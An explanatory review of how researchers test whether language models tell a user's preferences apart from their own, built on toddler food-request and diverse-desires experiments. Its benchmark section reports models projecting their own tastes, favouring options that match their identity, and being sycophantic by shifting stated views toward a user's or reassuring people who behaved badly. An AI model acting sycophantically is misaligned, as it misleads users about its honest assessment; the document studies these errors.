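# Testing whether language models represent others' preferences as distinct from their own

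## What the tests are meant to detect

The tests are meant to detect whether a language model can distinguish a person's preferences from its own. Researchers have begun to adapt them from simple tasks that developmental psychologists use to find out when a child stops assuming that everyone wants what the child wants. A model that cannot make this distinction will make mistakes in ordinary work, such as editing a letter.

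Suppose an assistant prefers short, formal prose and almost always picks the shorter, more formal of two versions of a letter. A user tells it that she likes long, chatty letters, then pastes in a two-page letter to her sister and asks for an edit. The assistant cuts the letter to half a page, removes the jokes, and changes "I can't wait" to "I look forward to seeing you".

The letter is hypothetical, but assistants do make people's writing more formal. In March 2026, for *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words got longer. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the changes about a third smaller, but most still went in the same direction. The shortening is less realistic, since Li, Chen and colleagues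 found in *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026) that current models tend to write too much, even for a user who wants terse replies.

### Preferences, desires and other minds

A preference is someone's comparison of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) writes it as "A prefers X to Y", which differs from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may dislike both. A desire has a single object, as when a person wants tea. On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Other theories link desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention or to learning from reward.

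Which theory is right matters a good deal if the question is whether a language model really desires anything. A model's choices are little evidence of whether it takes pleasure in them. Testers can use a thinner definition, in which a model's *own preference* is what it favours, judging by its choices or statements under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a model might choose differently if the tester rewords the question. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson made the more radical suggestion of defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states.

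The *attributed preference* is what the model thinks another person prefers. In the letter example, the assistant prefers a short, formal letter, while the user actually prefers a long, chatty one. The preference the assistant attributes to her is separate from both. The tester cannot observe it directly, but the assistant's edit is evidence of it, as is its answer when asked which version she would like.

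Attributing preferences to people is one part of *theory of mind*. In *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) define theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to understand that other people's states differ from one's own. They follow a scheme that separates desires from beliefs, and under desires they cite a 1997 food-request task in which a toddler must hand an adult the food that the adult likes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that when researchers ask whether a model "has" theory of mind, some mean that it gives the answers people give, while others mean that it arrives at them by the same kind of computation.

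Most research on theory of mind has dealt with beliefs, and its standard test is the *false-belief task*. In the classic version, from 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. Four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard. Three-year-olds typically say the drawer, where the chocolate really is. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers go from below chance to above chance as they get older, so the younger children are not just guessing. To pass, a child must understand that Maxi has a mental representation of the world and that it can be wrong. According to the same paper, understanding desire requires less, because a child can think of a desire simply as an inner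 urge towards something in the world. A liking for long letters also can't be false in the way that Maxi's belief is.

### Where an assistant's favourites come from

Developers make an assistant in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The text is full of people saying what they like, so the model learns which tastes are common and which tend to go together. It also comes to name some things more readily than others when someone asks for its favourite. In the second stage, human raters compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. If raters tend to reward formal prose, the model will tend to write formally. The raters do not know who will use the assistant, so their taste stands in for everyone else's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated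 Human Preferences* (2026) adds that ratings from mainly English-speaking, Western annotators reflect those annotators' cultural norms.

Training can therefore leave a model with preferences of its own and a picture of what the typical user prefers. The two will often agree because they come from the same text and the same raters, which makes a lot of evidence hard to interpret. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model revise 86 essays that students had written in 2021. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction, whereas the models made large changes in a common direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. The models may favour that kind of prose, or they may treat it as what anyone who asks for an edit would want, and the results fit both explanations.

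*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence that models have preferences of their own. When its experiments changed which model a language model took itself to be, the model's choices among job candidates and technologies shifted towards options that matched that identity. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely helped, and the models still favoured the matching option 64.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A general representation of what users like does not explain a preference that changes with the model's supposed identity.

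### Four ways to misjudge a user

*Projection* is an error in which the preference a model attributes to someone else is pulled towards its own. The assistant shortens the letter because it favours short letters and assumes the user does too. A toddler who gives someone the food the toddler likes may be making the same mistake. Projection differs from other errors in that it depends on the model's own preference, so the same assistant would have left the letter long if it had favoured long letters.

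An assistant can make the same edit because of a *default preference*, meaning what it assumes people in general want, whether or not it favours that itself. It would then shorten anyone's letter. Falling back on a default was the most common error in *FinPerMA* (2026), a test of how well agents (models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) remember and use what they learn about a person. Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could learn how a user likes to be helped, such as how much explanation to give or when to ask before acting. Without any memory of the user, the models picked the right setting 49.6% of the time, against 45.2% for random picks. Li and colleagues describe the models' default as one that suits "an average user". But they measured how a model behaves when it knows nothing about the person, and that behaviour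 could come from an assumption about people, the model's own preference or habit.

In *stereotyping*, the assistant takes one or two things the user has said or done, places her in a group and assumes she has the group's tastes. If she mentioned being a solicitor, for example, it might conclude that she wanted formal prose. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether models place users in groups this way, using 14,000 artificial conversations. In some of them, the user stated a gender at the start and then talked about hobbies, food or drinks that people associate with a different one. To see what the models had concluded, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. All three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) made assumptions about gender that contradicted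 what the user had said. These are small models, and a wrong guess about gender does not necessarily lead to a wrong guess about taste. *FinPerMA* (August 2026) tested something closer to taste, in larger models. Every model scored 4.5 to 11.2 points lower on users who did not fit their type.

The last error is failing to use a preference the user has stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who says she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A model that recommends jazz clubs may have lost track of her remark, attributed to her a preference she never expressed, or acknowledged that she dislikes jazz and recommended the clubs anyway. Zhao and colleagues score these as separate errors. When ten turns of unrelated chat came between the stated preference and a restaurant question, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected the preference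 in 7% of cases. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider what the user had said raised this to 91%, so it was evidently able to apply the preference in most of the cases where it had not.

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models do much better overall, but the problem remains. *Leto* (2026), a November paper on a memory system of that name, reran the same benchmark with agents that store notes on the user. Even when the preference was in the agent's input, the agent followed it only 64% of the time with Leto and 32% to 56% of the time with rival systems. Li and colleagues showed more clearly that a model can attribute the right preference to someone and still write a letter that doesn't follow it. They told their four models the user's preferred setting, and the models selected that setting in at least 96% of trials for every user. But for the five hardest settings,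 including terseness, only 60% of the replies written after a correct selection did what the setting required, compared with 95% for the other settings.

*Sycophancy* is the opposite error, in which the model shifts its own stated views or preferences towards the user's. For example, the assistant that always picked short letters now says that long, chatty letters are better in general, because the user has said that she likes them. Writing her a long letter would not be sycophantic, since she asked for help with a letter and likes them long. The model is being sycophantic when her taste changes its answer to a question that was not about her taste. One scoring guide in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's evaluation of something with the one it gives when not addressing a particular user, to judge how far the user's stated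 preference has shifted it. Another guide covers a more blatant kind of sycophancy, in which the model assures people who have behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

### What it takes to keep two preferences apart

A tester who sees only the shortened letter cannot tell which of the four errors produced it. The edit fits projection, because the assistant favours short letters. It would fit equally well if the assistant assumed that most people like them, relied on its view of solicitors, or understood the user's preference but did not apply it when writing. The edit is evidence only against sycophancy, since a sycophantic assistant would have moved towards the user's taste. The benchmarks just described record whether a model respected the user's preference, and some record how it failed. But they do not first establish what the model itself favours, so they cannot show that an error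 leans towards the model's own preference.

Good edits can also mislead testers about whether the assistant represents the user's preferences. Suppose a user likes short, formal letters, and the assistant both prefers them and writes them by default. The user will be pleased whether the assistant projects its own preference onto him or treats all users alike. Testers can detect projection only with a user whose preference differs from the assistant's. To distinguish projection from treating everyone alike, they also need cases where the assistant's own preference differs from its default. This requires controls that vary one preference while holding the others fixed.

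A model represents someone else's preference as distinct from its own only if the two can vary independently and each affects the answers to which it is relevant. For example, if an assistant favours short letters and a user says she no longer likes long ones, the assistant should change its prediction of which version she would choose, but not its answer about which version it favours itself. A second assistant that favours long letters should answer differently about itself but make the same prediction about her.

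Correctly predicting the user's preferences is therefore not enough to show that a model represents them as distinct from its own. An assistant that gave the user's preference in reply to every question, including questions about its own, would predict her choices perfectly and edit her letter well. But it would have only her preference to work with, and a test with questions only about her would not detect this.

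## The food-request experiment with toddlers

By the mid-1990s, psychologists had good evidence that children of about two and a half can reason about what other people want. The standard tasks relied on language, though, so younger children might have failed them only because they could not follow the story or answer the questions. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, replaced the questions with a request for food, which a toddler can answer by handing some over.

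### How the task works

The experimenter first plays a short give-and-take game with toys so that the child gets used to handing her things. She then puts out a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli and gives the child 45 seconds to taste them. Repacholi and Gopnik picked these foods because they expected almost every toddler to prefer the crackers. A parent sits slightly behind the child and pretends to read a magazine, in case the child looks round for help.

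Next the experimenter moves the bowls out of reach and tastes both foods. She reacts to one with delight and to the other with disgust, for about ten seconds each. If she dislikes the crackers, she says "Eww! Crackers! Eww! I tasted the crackers! Eww!" When she likes a food, she says "Mmm!" instead of "Eww!" She avoids "yummy" and "yucky" because only some toddlers would know the words.

Repacholi and Gopnik randomly assigned the children in each age group to one of two conditions. In the *matched condition*, the experimenter enjoyed the crackers and found the broccoli disgusting, so her taste matched a typical toddler's. In the *mismatched condition*, she enjoyed the broccoli and found the crackers disgusting.

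Finally, she holds out one hand, palm up, midway between the two bowls, and asks "Can you give me some?" as she slides the tray towards the child. Her face and voice are neutral. "Some" could mean either food, and the child can work out which only from her earlier reactions. If the child gives her nothing, she asks again during another 45 seconds of tasting. She never asks while the child is holding food or reaching for a bowl, because the child might think she wanted that particular food.

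### What the children handed over

The final sample consisted of 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. At the start, 93% of them preferred the crackers. Because 68% of the younger children and 30% of the older ones never gave the experimenter any food, Repacholi and Gopnik could analyse the choices of only 26 younger and 55 older children.

In the matched condition, the two ages did about equally well, with 72% of the 14-month-olds and 76% of the 18-month-olds giving her a cracker. In the mismatched condition, where she had just shown disgust at the crackers, 87% of the 14-month-olds who responded still gave her one, compared with 31% of the 18-month-olds. The cracker is the *egocentric option* in this condition, meaning the answer that would be right if she shared the child's preference.

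Age also made a difference among the 18-month-olds. When Repacholi and Gopnik split them at their median age, about 18 months and one week, the younger half made errors 50% of the time in the mismatched condition, compared with 8% for the older half.

These percentages are based on only 34 children who responded in the mismatched condition. Of these, 26 were 18-month-olds, so the 87% is seven of the eight younger children. If two of those seven had given broccoli instead, the difference between the ages would no longer have been statistically significant. The drop from 50% to 8% is from seven errors among 14 children to one among 12. Even the main result, that 18 of the 26 older children correctly gave broccoli, is not strong evidence by itself, because random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13.

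The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence. Among the 18-month-olds who responded, 69% gave broccoli to an adult who had enjoyed broccoli, but only 24% gave it to one who had enjoyed crackers. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the 18-month-olds as a group took account of the adult's reactions.

Many 14-month-olds gave nothing, 81% in the mismatched condition and 54% in the matched one, which complicates the result for that age group. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that an adult who liked broccoli confused some of them. These children may have noticed that her taste differed from theirs without knowing what to do about it. If so, the eight who responded were not typical of their age, and the 87% figure overstates how egocentric 14-month-olds are. Among the 18-month-olds, the share who gave nothing did not differ significantly between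 conditions.

### What the controls rule out

A toddler could hand over broccoli selfishly, to get rid of it and keep the crackers. In the mismatched condition, this would look like understanding what the adult wants. The matched condition distinguishes the two, because a selfish child would also give broccoli to an adult who had just shown disgust at it. The table shows what a child who prefers crackers would do under four simple strategies.

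| How the child chooses | Matched: the adult enjoyed crackers | Mismatched: the adult enjoyed broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the food the child likes | Cracker (correct) | Cracker (wrong) |
| Gives away the food the child dislikes | Broccoli (wrong) | Broccoli (correct) |
| Picks at random | Correct half the time | Correct half the time |
| Gives the food the adult enjoyed | Cracker (correct) | Broccoli (correct) |

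Only the last strategy succeeds in both conditions, and the 18-month-olds came closest to it. A text version of the task for a language model needs both conditions for the same reason. Six of the older children held out a piece of food and then snatched it back, and every time it was a food that both they and the adult liked. Repacholi and Gopnik take this as a sign that the children knew what she wanted but didn't want to give it up.

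The second tasting period checked whether the adult's delight had changed the children's own tastes. A child persuaded that broccoli was delicious could have given it to her while still assuming that everyone shared the child's taste. But after the display, 92% of the children still preferred the crackers, and only three moved towards broccoli after seeing her enjoy it. A few children had not preferred crackers in the first place, so Repacholi and Gopnik reran the analysis with nine children moved to the condition that fitted their actual taste, and the results did not change.

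The position of the adult's hand matters because a one-year-old will often pass someone the object that person is looking at or reaching for, which requires no idea of what the person likes. A hand midway between the bowls gives the child no such cue. The people who coded the videotapes watched them without sound, so hearing which food the adult had praised could not influence what they recorded.

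Language does not seem to explain the results either. Parents reported that all the 18-month-olds and all but four of the 14-month-olds understood a spoken request to give something. About 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet use a word for desire, such as "want", and those who did were no more likely to choose correctly.

Almost all the children liked crackers, so the experiment cannot show why a 14-month-old gives the adult a cracker. The child may assume that the adult shares the child's taste, or may think that crackers are the nicer food and that anybody would want them. Repacholi and Gopnik acknowledge that their data fit both explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would need children who like something that they know most people don't.

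### Other explanations for the older children's success

The 18-month-olds may have given the adult the food that had made her smile because they wanted to see her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the 14-month-olds and the younger 18-month-olds should then have done the same. They add that the children found the adult's disgust more interesting than her pleasure and laughed at it, so a child who wanted to repeat a reaction would probably have chosen the food that disgusted her. The second reply is better, because the first would not persuade someone who thinks that older toddlers are just better at remembering which food went with which face.

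The children might also have believed that broccoli was nasty for everyone and played along because they thought the adult was only pretending to like it. Repacholi and Gopnik cannot rule this out completely, but they think it unlikely. The adult actually ate the broccoli, which she would not have needed to do in a game. Children of this age are only starting to pretend that one object is another, such as using a block as a car, and pretending that nasty food is nice is more complicated. A child who saw the display as a game would also have had to decide whether the request was part of it, and the adult's neutral manner gave no sign that it was.

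Neither reply shows that the children understood desires as states of mind. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* (2013), a review, points out that a child can pass by noticing that this adult and broccoli "go together", without thinking of the adult as having a different view of the food the child dislikes. Linking foods to particular people is more than the 14-month-olds did in this experiment, but it is a much simpler ability than the one people often credit to children who pass.

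*Understanding others’ preferences* (2024) tested older children from three societies, who chose foods in competition with someone whose preferences they had seen and who showed no emotion while eating. Children of five and over chose their favourite food when the competitor preferred something else, and avoided it when both wanted it. An association between a food and a happy face can't explain these choices, but we can infer little from the result about what 18-month-olds are doing.

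### Teaching younger infants that tastes differ

If children learn at around 18 months that tastes differ, it should be possible to teach them sooner. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) treats the change as a rational response to evidence. Young children mostly see people agree about what is nice, so the theory that everyone has the same tastes is simple and explains most of what they see. As they see more disagreement, the theory that each person has their own tastes begins to explain the evidence better.

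The mathematical version is the mixed multinomial logit, which economists use to predict what consumers will buy. Each feature of an option, such as saltiness, adds to or subtracts from its appeal, and the weight a feature carries can vary from person to person. People are more likely to choose an option when it appeals to them more than the alternatives do. An observer can therefore infer a person's probable weights from their choices. The model implies that infants who see plenty of disagreement should give up the assumption of shared tastes earlier.

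*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) tested 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months. First, an adult asked each infant for food, and she always liked the food that the infant did not. Fifteen infants gave her the food she liked, 34 gave her the other food and six gave her nothing.

The 40 infants who had failed then went through training. Half of them watched two adults disagree about toys. For example, one adult was delighted by toy dogs and disgusted by toy trucks, while the other reacted the opposite way. One of the adults also tasted a pair of foods and disagreed with the infant about them. The other 20 infants saw similar displays, but the adults agreed with each other about the toys, and the one who tasted the foods agreed with the infant.

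Immediately after training, seven of the 20 infants in each group passed another mismatched test. The next day, with new foods, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement passed, while the other group stayed at seven. The second group is important because Doan and colleagues trained only infants who had failed, and some of them would have passed a later test by luck. Luck would have helped both groups equally.

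The infants could simply have learned from the training to give people the opposite of what they liked themselves. To test this, Doan and colleagues gave 20 more infants the same training in disagreement but ended with a matched test, in which the adult liked the same food as the infant. Only seven infants gave her the food they liked less themselves, compared with 15 in the first experiment. This is good evidence that the infants had not just learned to give the opposite. It is weaker evidence that they had understood her taste, because 13 correct choices out of 20 is not reliably better than chance, and 14-month-olds without any training had done about as well in Repacholi and Gopnik's matched condition.

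Doan and colleagues had not predicted that the improvement would appear only on the second day. They suggest that the first day's test may have served as another example of disagreement, or that sleep helped the infants consolidate what they had seen. They also warn that their samples were small and that the experiment needed repeating. The training effect is promising, but it would be risky to rely heavily on a result from 40 infants.

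### Do younger toddlers fail because they are egocentric?

*Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015) found that 14-month-olds have trouble even when the adult's taste does not conflict with theirs. The experiments used toys and household objects, such as a teddy bear and a ball, and the adult did not express disgust.

The researchers first checked that 14-month-olds notice what someone is reaching for. Eighteen toddlers watched an adult reach repeatedly for the same one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the toddlers looked longer when she reached for the other object than when she reached for the same object in its new place. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the toddlers had apparently registered which object she was after.

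In the next experiment, another group of 14-month-olds had to use that information. The adult reached three times for one of the objects. Both objects then moved to where the child could get them but the adult could not see or reach them. She looked puzzled, held out her hand and asked for help. The toddlers were willing, and gave her something on 72% of the trials. But over four trials they gave her the object she had chosen 1.28 times on average and the other one 1.61 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Toddlers who watched her reach six to 12 times beforehand still did not favor the object she had chosen.

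The toddlers did much better when the adult could see the objects and was reaching for one of them as she asked. On the first trial in which they gave anything, 24 of 36 toddlers handed her the object she was reaching for. Whether she had previously chosen that object or the other one made no significant difference. Hobbs and Spelke conclude that 14-month-olds use a person's current actions, not her earlier ones, to decide how to help.

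In the food-request task, the adult's hand and eyes give no clue to what she wants, so a 14-month-old who can't use her earlier reactions has no evidence of her preference. The child may hand her a cracker simply because the child finds crackers more appealing, without having any opinion about what she likes. That choice would be egocentric, but it would not be projection, which requires the child to attribute a preference to her. A wrong answer that matches the child's own taste is therefore not enough to show that the child thinks the adult shares it. However, an inability to use past behaviour does not by itself explain why the toddlers in the food-request task leaned towards their own favourite when those in the helping task chose about evenly.

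Hobbs and Spelke also tested 24-month-olds in the version where the adult could not see the objects. These children gave her the object she had chosen 2.78 times, against 1.56 times for the other object. On the first trial, however, only ten gave the right object, while seven gave the wrong one and one gave both. That is a shaky result for children six months older than those who passed the food-request task. They also had weaker evidence. Reaching for a teddy bear three times suggests a preference for it over the ball, but much less clearly than saying "Eww!" at a cracker shows dislike.

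### How well the finding has held up

The younger toddlers' failure has held up better than the 18-month-olds' success. Across Doan and colleagues' two experiments, 76 infants gave the adult something in the test before training, and 52 of them (68%) gave her the food they themselves liked. That is well above chance and based on many more children than the original eight. The bias is weaker than the original 87%, although some of these infants were nearly 18 months old.

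The success at 18 months depends more on the details of the test. Hobbs and Spelke cite two later studies, from 2012 and 2013, as evidence that older toddlers' ability to set aside their own preference is "fragile". Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018), in *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, gave 18-month-olds two sets of tasks meant to measure the same four abilities, including understanding desires. In one set, the infants helped an adult, and in the other, the researchers recorded how long the infants looked at unexpected events. Only some of the original findings replicated, and infants who did well on one desire task were not significantly more likely to do well on the other. The two tasks may measure different things, or a toddler's behaviour on a few trials may be too erratic to measure much. Either way, passing one task at 18 months is weak evidence that a particular child has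 a general understanding of desires.

A different kind of experiment supports a change during the second year, though it doesn't establish the exact age. Hobbs and Spelke describe work by Ma and Xu (2011), in which an adult took six boring objects from a jar that contained mostly interesting ones. Children aged 22 months inferred that she liked the boring kind and later gave her one. When the jar had contained only boring objects and she had no choice, they gave her something more interesting. Children aged 16 months did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

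Parents put the change later. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their child understood that other people sometimes have different desires, using liking broccoli as the example. Based on answers for about a thousand children under four, they estimate that a quarter of children understand this at 22 to 23 months, half at 28 to 29 months and three-quarters at 32 to 33 months. These ages may be too late, because parents may only notice the ability once a child can talk about it. Hoicka and colleagues also gave some children the food-request task, but the adult always disliked the child's favourite. There was no matched condition, so a child who gave away the broccoli to keep the crackers would have passed.

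It is therefore safer to say that some children begin to pass at 18 months, when the display is vivid and responding is easy, than that children understand by that age that tastes differ. Their own desires can still interfere years later. In *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010) asked children to choose a present for their mother when her taste differed from theirs. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds. In a second experiment, children of all three ages chose a suitable present significantly more often if their own desire had already been satisfied.

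## Later desire tasks and the order in which children pass them

From about two and a half, children can follow a short story and answer questions about it, so a tester can ask them directly what someone wants. Psychologists have used such questions to test whether a child can predict what a person will do, keep track of two people who want opposite things, or accept that someone wants something bad. Most children pass the easiest of these tasks by about age three, and adults still make mistakes on the hardest.

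### Predicting what someone will do

Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, acted out stories for 16 children, most of them aged between two and a half and three. In one story, Sam wants to find his rabbit, which might be in the shed or the garden, and take it to school. Sam looks in the garden and finds a dog. The child then says whether Sam will look in the shed or go to school. In another story, Johnny wants to find his dog, finds it and has no reason to keep looking. Thirteen of the 16 children made at least five correct predictions out of six.

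Sam and Johnny both find a dog, so a child who thought dogs attract everyone would expect both to stop looking. The children got both halves of such pairs right 22 times out of 32, compared with about eight expected from guessing. But they could have done this by wanting the rabbit themselves and saying what they would do next.

To rule this out, Wellman and Woolley told 20 children, aged about three, stories in which the character's desire differed from the child's. For example, a child who would rather play with sand outside heard that Betsy wanted to do puzzles in the classroom, then predicted where she would go. Seventeen of the 20 children got all three stories right. Similar stories about beliefs were harder. The child guessed which of two places a puppy was in, heard that Sam thought it was in the other place, then predicted where he would look. Only nine children got all three right.

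### The diverse-desires task and the theory-of-mind scale

The *diverse-desires task* has almost the same form as Betsy's story. The version in *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014), from Success for Kids with Hearing Loss, uses a toy man called Mr. Jones and drawings of a carrot and a cookie. The tester first asks which snack the child would like best. If the child picks the cookie, the tester says that Mr. Jones likes carrots and doesn't like cookies. If the child picks the carrot, the tester says that he likes cookies. The child then predicts which snack Mr. Jones will choose.

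Because the tester first asks which snack the child prefers, Mr. Jones's preference always differs from the child's own, whereas in the food-request task it differs only from a typical child's. But the diverse-desires task has no condition in which Mr. Jones and the child like the same snack, so a child can pass by always naming the snack they did not choose, or by repeating the food that the tester has just said Mr. Jones likes. Wellman and Woolley made repetition less reliable by stating both what Betsy wanted and what she did not want, and varying which came first.

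In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu made diverse desires the first step of a five-step scale. According to the entry on theory of mind in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the steps test whether a child understands that people can:

1. want different things (diverse desires)
2. hold different beliefs about the same situation (diverse beliefs)
3. be ignorant of something (knowledge access)
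4. believe something false (false belief)
5. feel one emotion and show another (hidden emotion)

Wellman and Liu tested 75 children aged about three to six. Nearly all passed the diverse desires task, about three in five passed false belief, and about one in three passed hidden emotion. The tasks formed a scale, meaning that most of the children fitted a pattern in which a child who passed a harder task had also passed all the easier ones. A child's total score therefore shows roughly which tasks the child passed. For example, a child with three passes probably passed diverse desires, diverse beliefs and knowledge access. The pattern does not show that each step makes the next one possible.

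The order differs somewhat between countries. Children in North America and Europe usually pass diverse beliefs before knowledge access, while children in China, Japan and Singapore pass them in the reverse order. Diverse desires comes first in both orders. The encyclopedia entry links the difference to how parents talk, since Chinese parents put more emphasis on knowing things and American parents on what people think. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia, and also found a largely common sequence with some cultural differences.

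Deaf children in the United States and Australia pass the steps in the same order as hearing children there. But deaf children with hearing parents often reach the later steps years late, apparently because they miss out on conversation about what people think and want. The speed of development therefore depends a good deal on experience, and a language model, which learns from text, may not pass the steps in the same order as a child.

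### Whether children understand desires before beliefs

On the scale, children pass the diverse-desires task well before the false-belief task. Many psychologists conclude that children understand desires as subjective before they understand beliefs that way, a position called the *asymmetry view*. A subjective desire makes an outcome good from one person's point of view, even if it is bad from someone else's. Josef Perner and his colleagues defend the *symmetry view*, which holds that children come to understand both as subjective at around four, because both require the idea of a point of view.

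According to the symmetry view, younger children rely on *objective desirability*. They think of outcomes as simply good or bad, though different outcomes can be good for different people. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, compare this to knowing that rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for humans. A child can know this without imagining how a hyena sees the meat. A toddler in the food-request task might think that broccoli is good for adults and crackers for children. A child can also pass the diverse-desires task by thinking that carrots are good for Mr. Jones.

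This explanation does not work when two people want incompatible things. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *"This way!", "No! That way!"*, give the example of one person who wants a cat to eat a cracker and another who wants it to eat broccoli instead. A child who had only the idea of objective desirability would have to think that the cat's eating the cracker was both good and not good. To make sense of the disagreement, the child has to understand that it is good from one person's point of view and bad from the other's. The symmetry view therefore predicts that children will fail tasks with incompatible desires until they can pass the false-belief task.

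An early experiment seemed to confirm this. In 1995, Moore and colleagues had three-year-olds play a jigsaw game against a puppet called Fat Cat. At first both players needed a card of the same colour, but eventually the child needed one colour and Fat Cat needed the other. The experimenters then asked which colour Fat Cat wanted now and which the child had wanted earlier. Only seven of 20 children answered both questions correctly. The children tended to say that Fat Cat wanted the colour they needed, which is what projection would produce. However, the game was complicated. To work out what Fat Cat wanted, the child had to remember which piece he was missing, which box it was in and which colour of card would open that box.

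Rakoczy and colleagues used a simpler story. Susi and Tom are in a boat together. Susi says the boat should go to the tree, Tom says it should go to the house, and they quarrel. The wind blows the boat to the tree. The experimenter asks where each wanted it to go, and whether each is now happy or sad. In another version, Susi and Tom each have a boat, so both could get what they want.

Nearly all of the 24 children, aged three to three and a half, failed the false-belief task. But they correctly named both characters' desires more than 80% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Whether the characters shared a boat made no significant difference. The children correctly named both characters' emotions only about half the time.

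Children could have answered the questions about desires by repeating what Susi and Tom had said. Rakoczy and colleagues reply that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task even when the experimenter tells them what the character believes and they could answer by repeating it. They then ran a second experiment in which repetition would not help. Two players share a sticker book with room for only one of two stickers. A marble rolls down a tube and comes out on the left or the right, and the sticker on that side goes into the book. The players say which sticker they want, and the child has to work out where each wants the marble to roll.

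Of 32 children, 19 gave both correct answers when two dolls played the sticker game, 18 did so when they played against a puppet themselves, and only 10 passed the false-belief task. The difference was smaller among the 20 children who had understood the false-belief story the first time they heard it. Of these, 13 passed each version of the sticker game and 9 passed the false-belief task, which is not a significant difference. Some of the children who failed the false-belief task may therefore have lost track of the story.

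*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (2018) points out another problem with the boat story. The boat could still go to the house later, so Tom's desire does not strictly conflict with what has happened. The researchers replaced it with stories about what someone wanted "right now". A puppet might say that a mother wanted her daughter to be sitting in the grocery cart right now, and each three-year-old judged whether the puppet was right. The 44 children mostly judged these sentences correctly, and did about as well when the mother's desire conflicted with what the daughter was doing.

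### Competition and bad desires

Defenders of the symmetry view replied that the boat story is still too easy, because a child can think about where Susi wants to go, forget her, and then think about where Tom wants to go. They proposed competitive games as a better test, because a player who wants to win has a reason to deny the other player something even without gaining directly from it. In a 2013 experiment, Priewasser and colleagues had children race to fill a stand with beads, which they could take from a shared pot or from a rival's stand. Children who took beads from their rivals tended to pass the false-belief task.

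*Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?* (Proft, Hoss and colleagues, 2021) tested 81 three-year-olds with both kinds of game. The child and a puppet called Sticky each needed two blocks to cross a river and win a glittery sticker. An arrow pointed to one of two trays, and the players received the blocks on that tray. In the incompatible-desires game, one tray held a block for the child and the other a block for Sticky. In the competitive game, one tray held a block for the child only, and the other held a block for each of them. The child would get a block either way, but a competitive child should want the arrow to point to the first tray.

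To get a trial right, a child had to say correctly where they and Sticky each wanted the arrow to point. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Proft and colleagues looked separately at the 60 children who had failed at least one of two false-belief trials. These children got 56% of trials right in the incompatible-desires game and about 41% in the competitive one, both significantly above chance. But when they could choose a tray themselves in the competitive game, they showed no significant preference for the one that left Sticky without a block.

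This is evidence against the symmetry view, though the competitive game is an imperfect test. A child who was happy for both players to get a block gave the "wrong" answer about their own desire, so they failed the trial even if they knew what Sticky wanted. On the other hand, children could work out what Sticky wanted just by looking for Sticky's block, without thinking about the competition.

Schünemann and colleagues used bad desires instead, because the two sides agree that objective desirability cannot explain them. A child who thinks only about what is good cannot make sense of someone wanting to ruin a friend's painting. In earlier studies, children under four typically said that a character who had wanted to push someone off a swing, and succeeded, would feel bad. But those children had to infer an emotion as well as a desire.

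In the new experiment, a puppet called Tom says of an absent frog's painting, "Monkey should tear the painting." Monkey cannot see Tom and puts the painting on a shelf. The experimenter asks what Tom wanted Monkey to do and what Monkey actually did. In neutral stories, Tom wants something harmless, such as for Monkey to hang a necklace on a stand.

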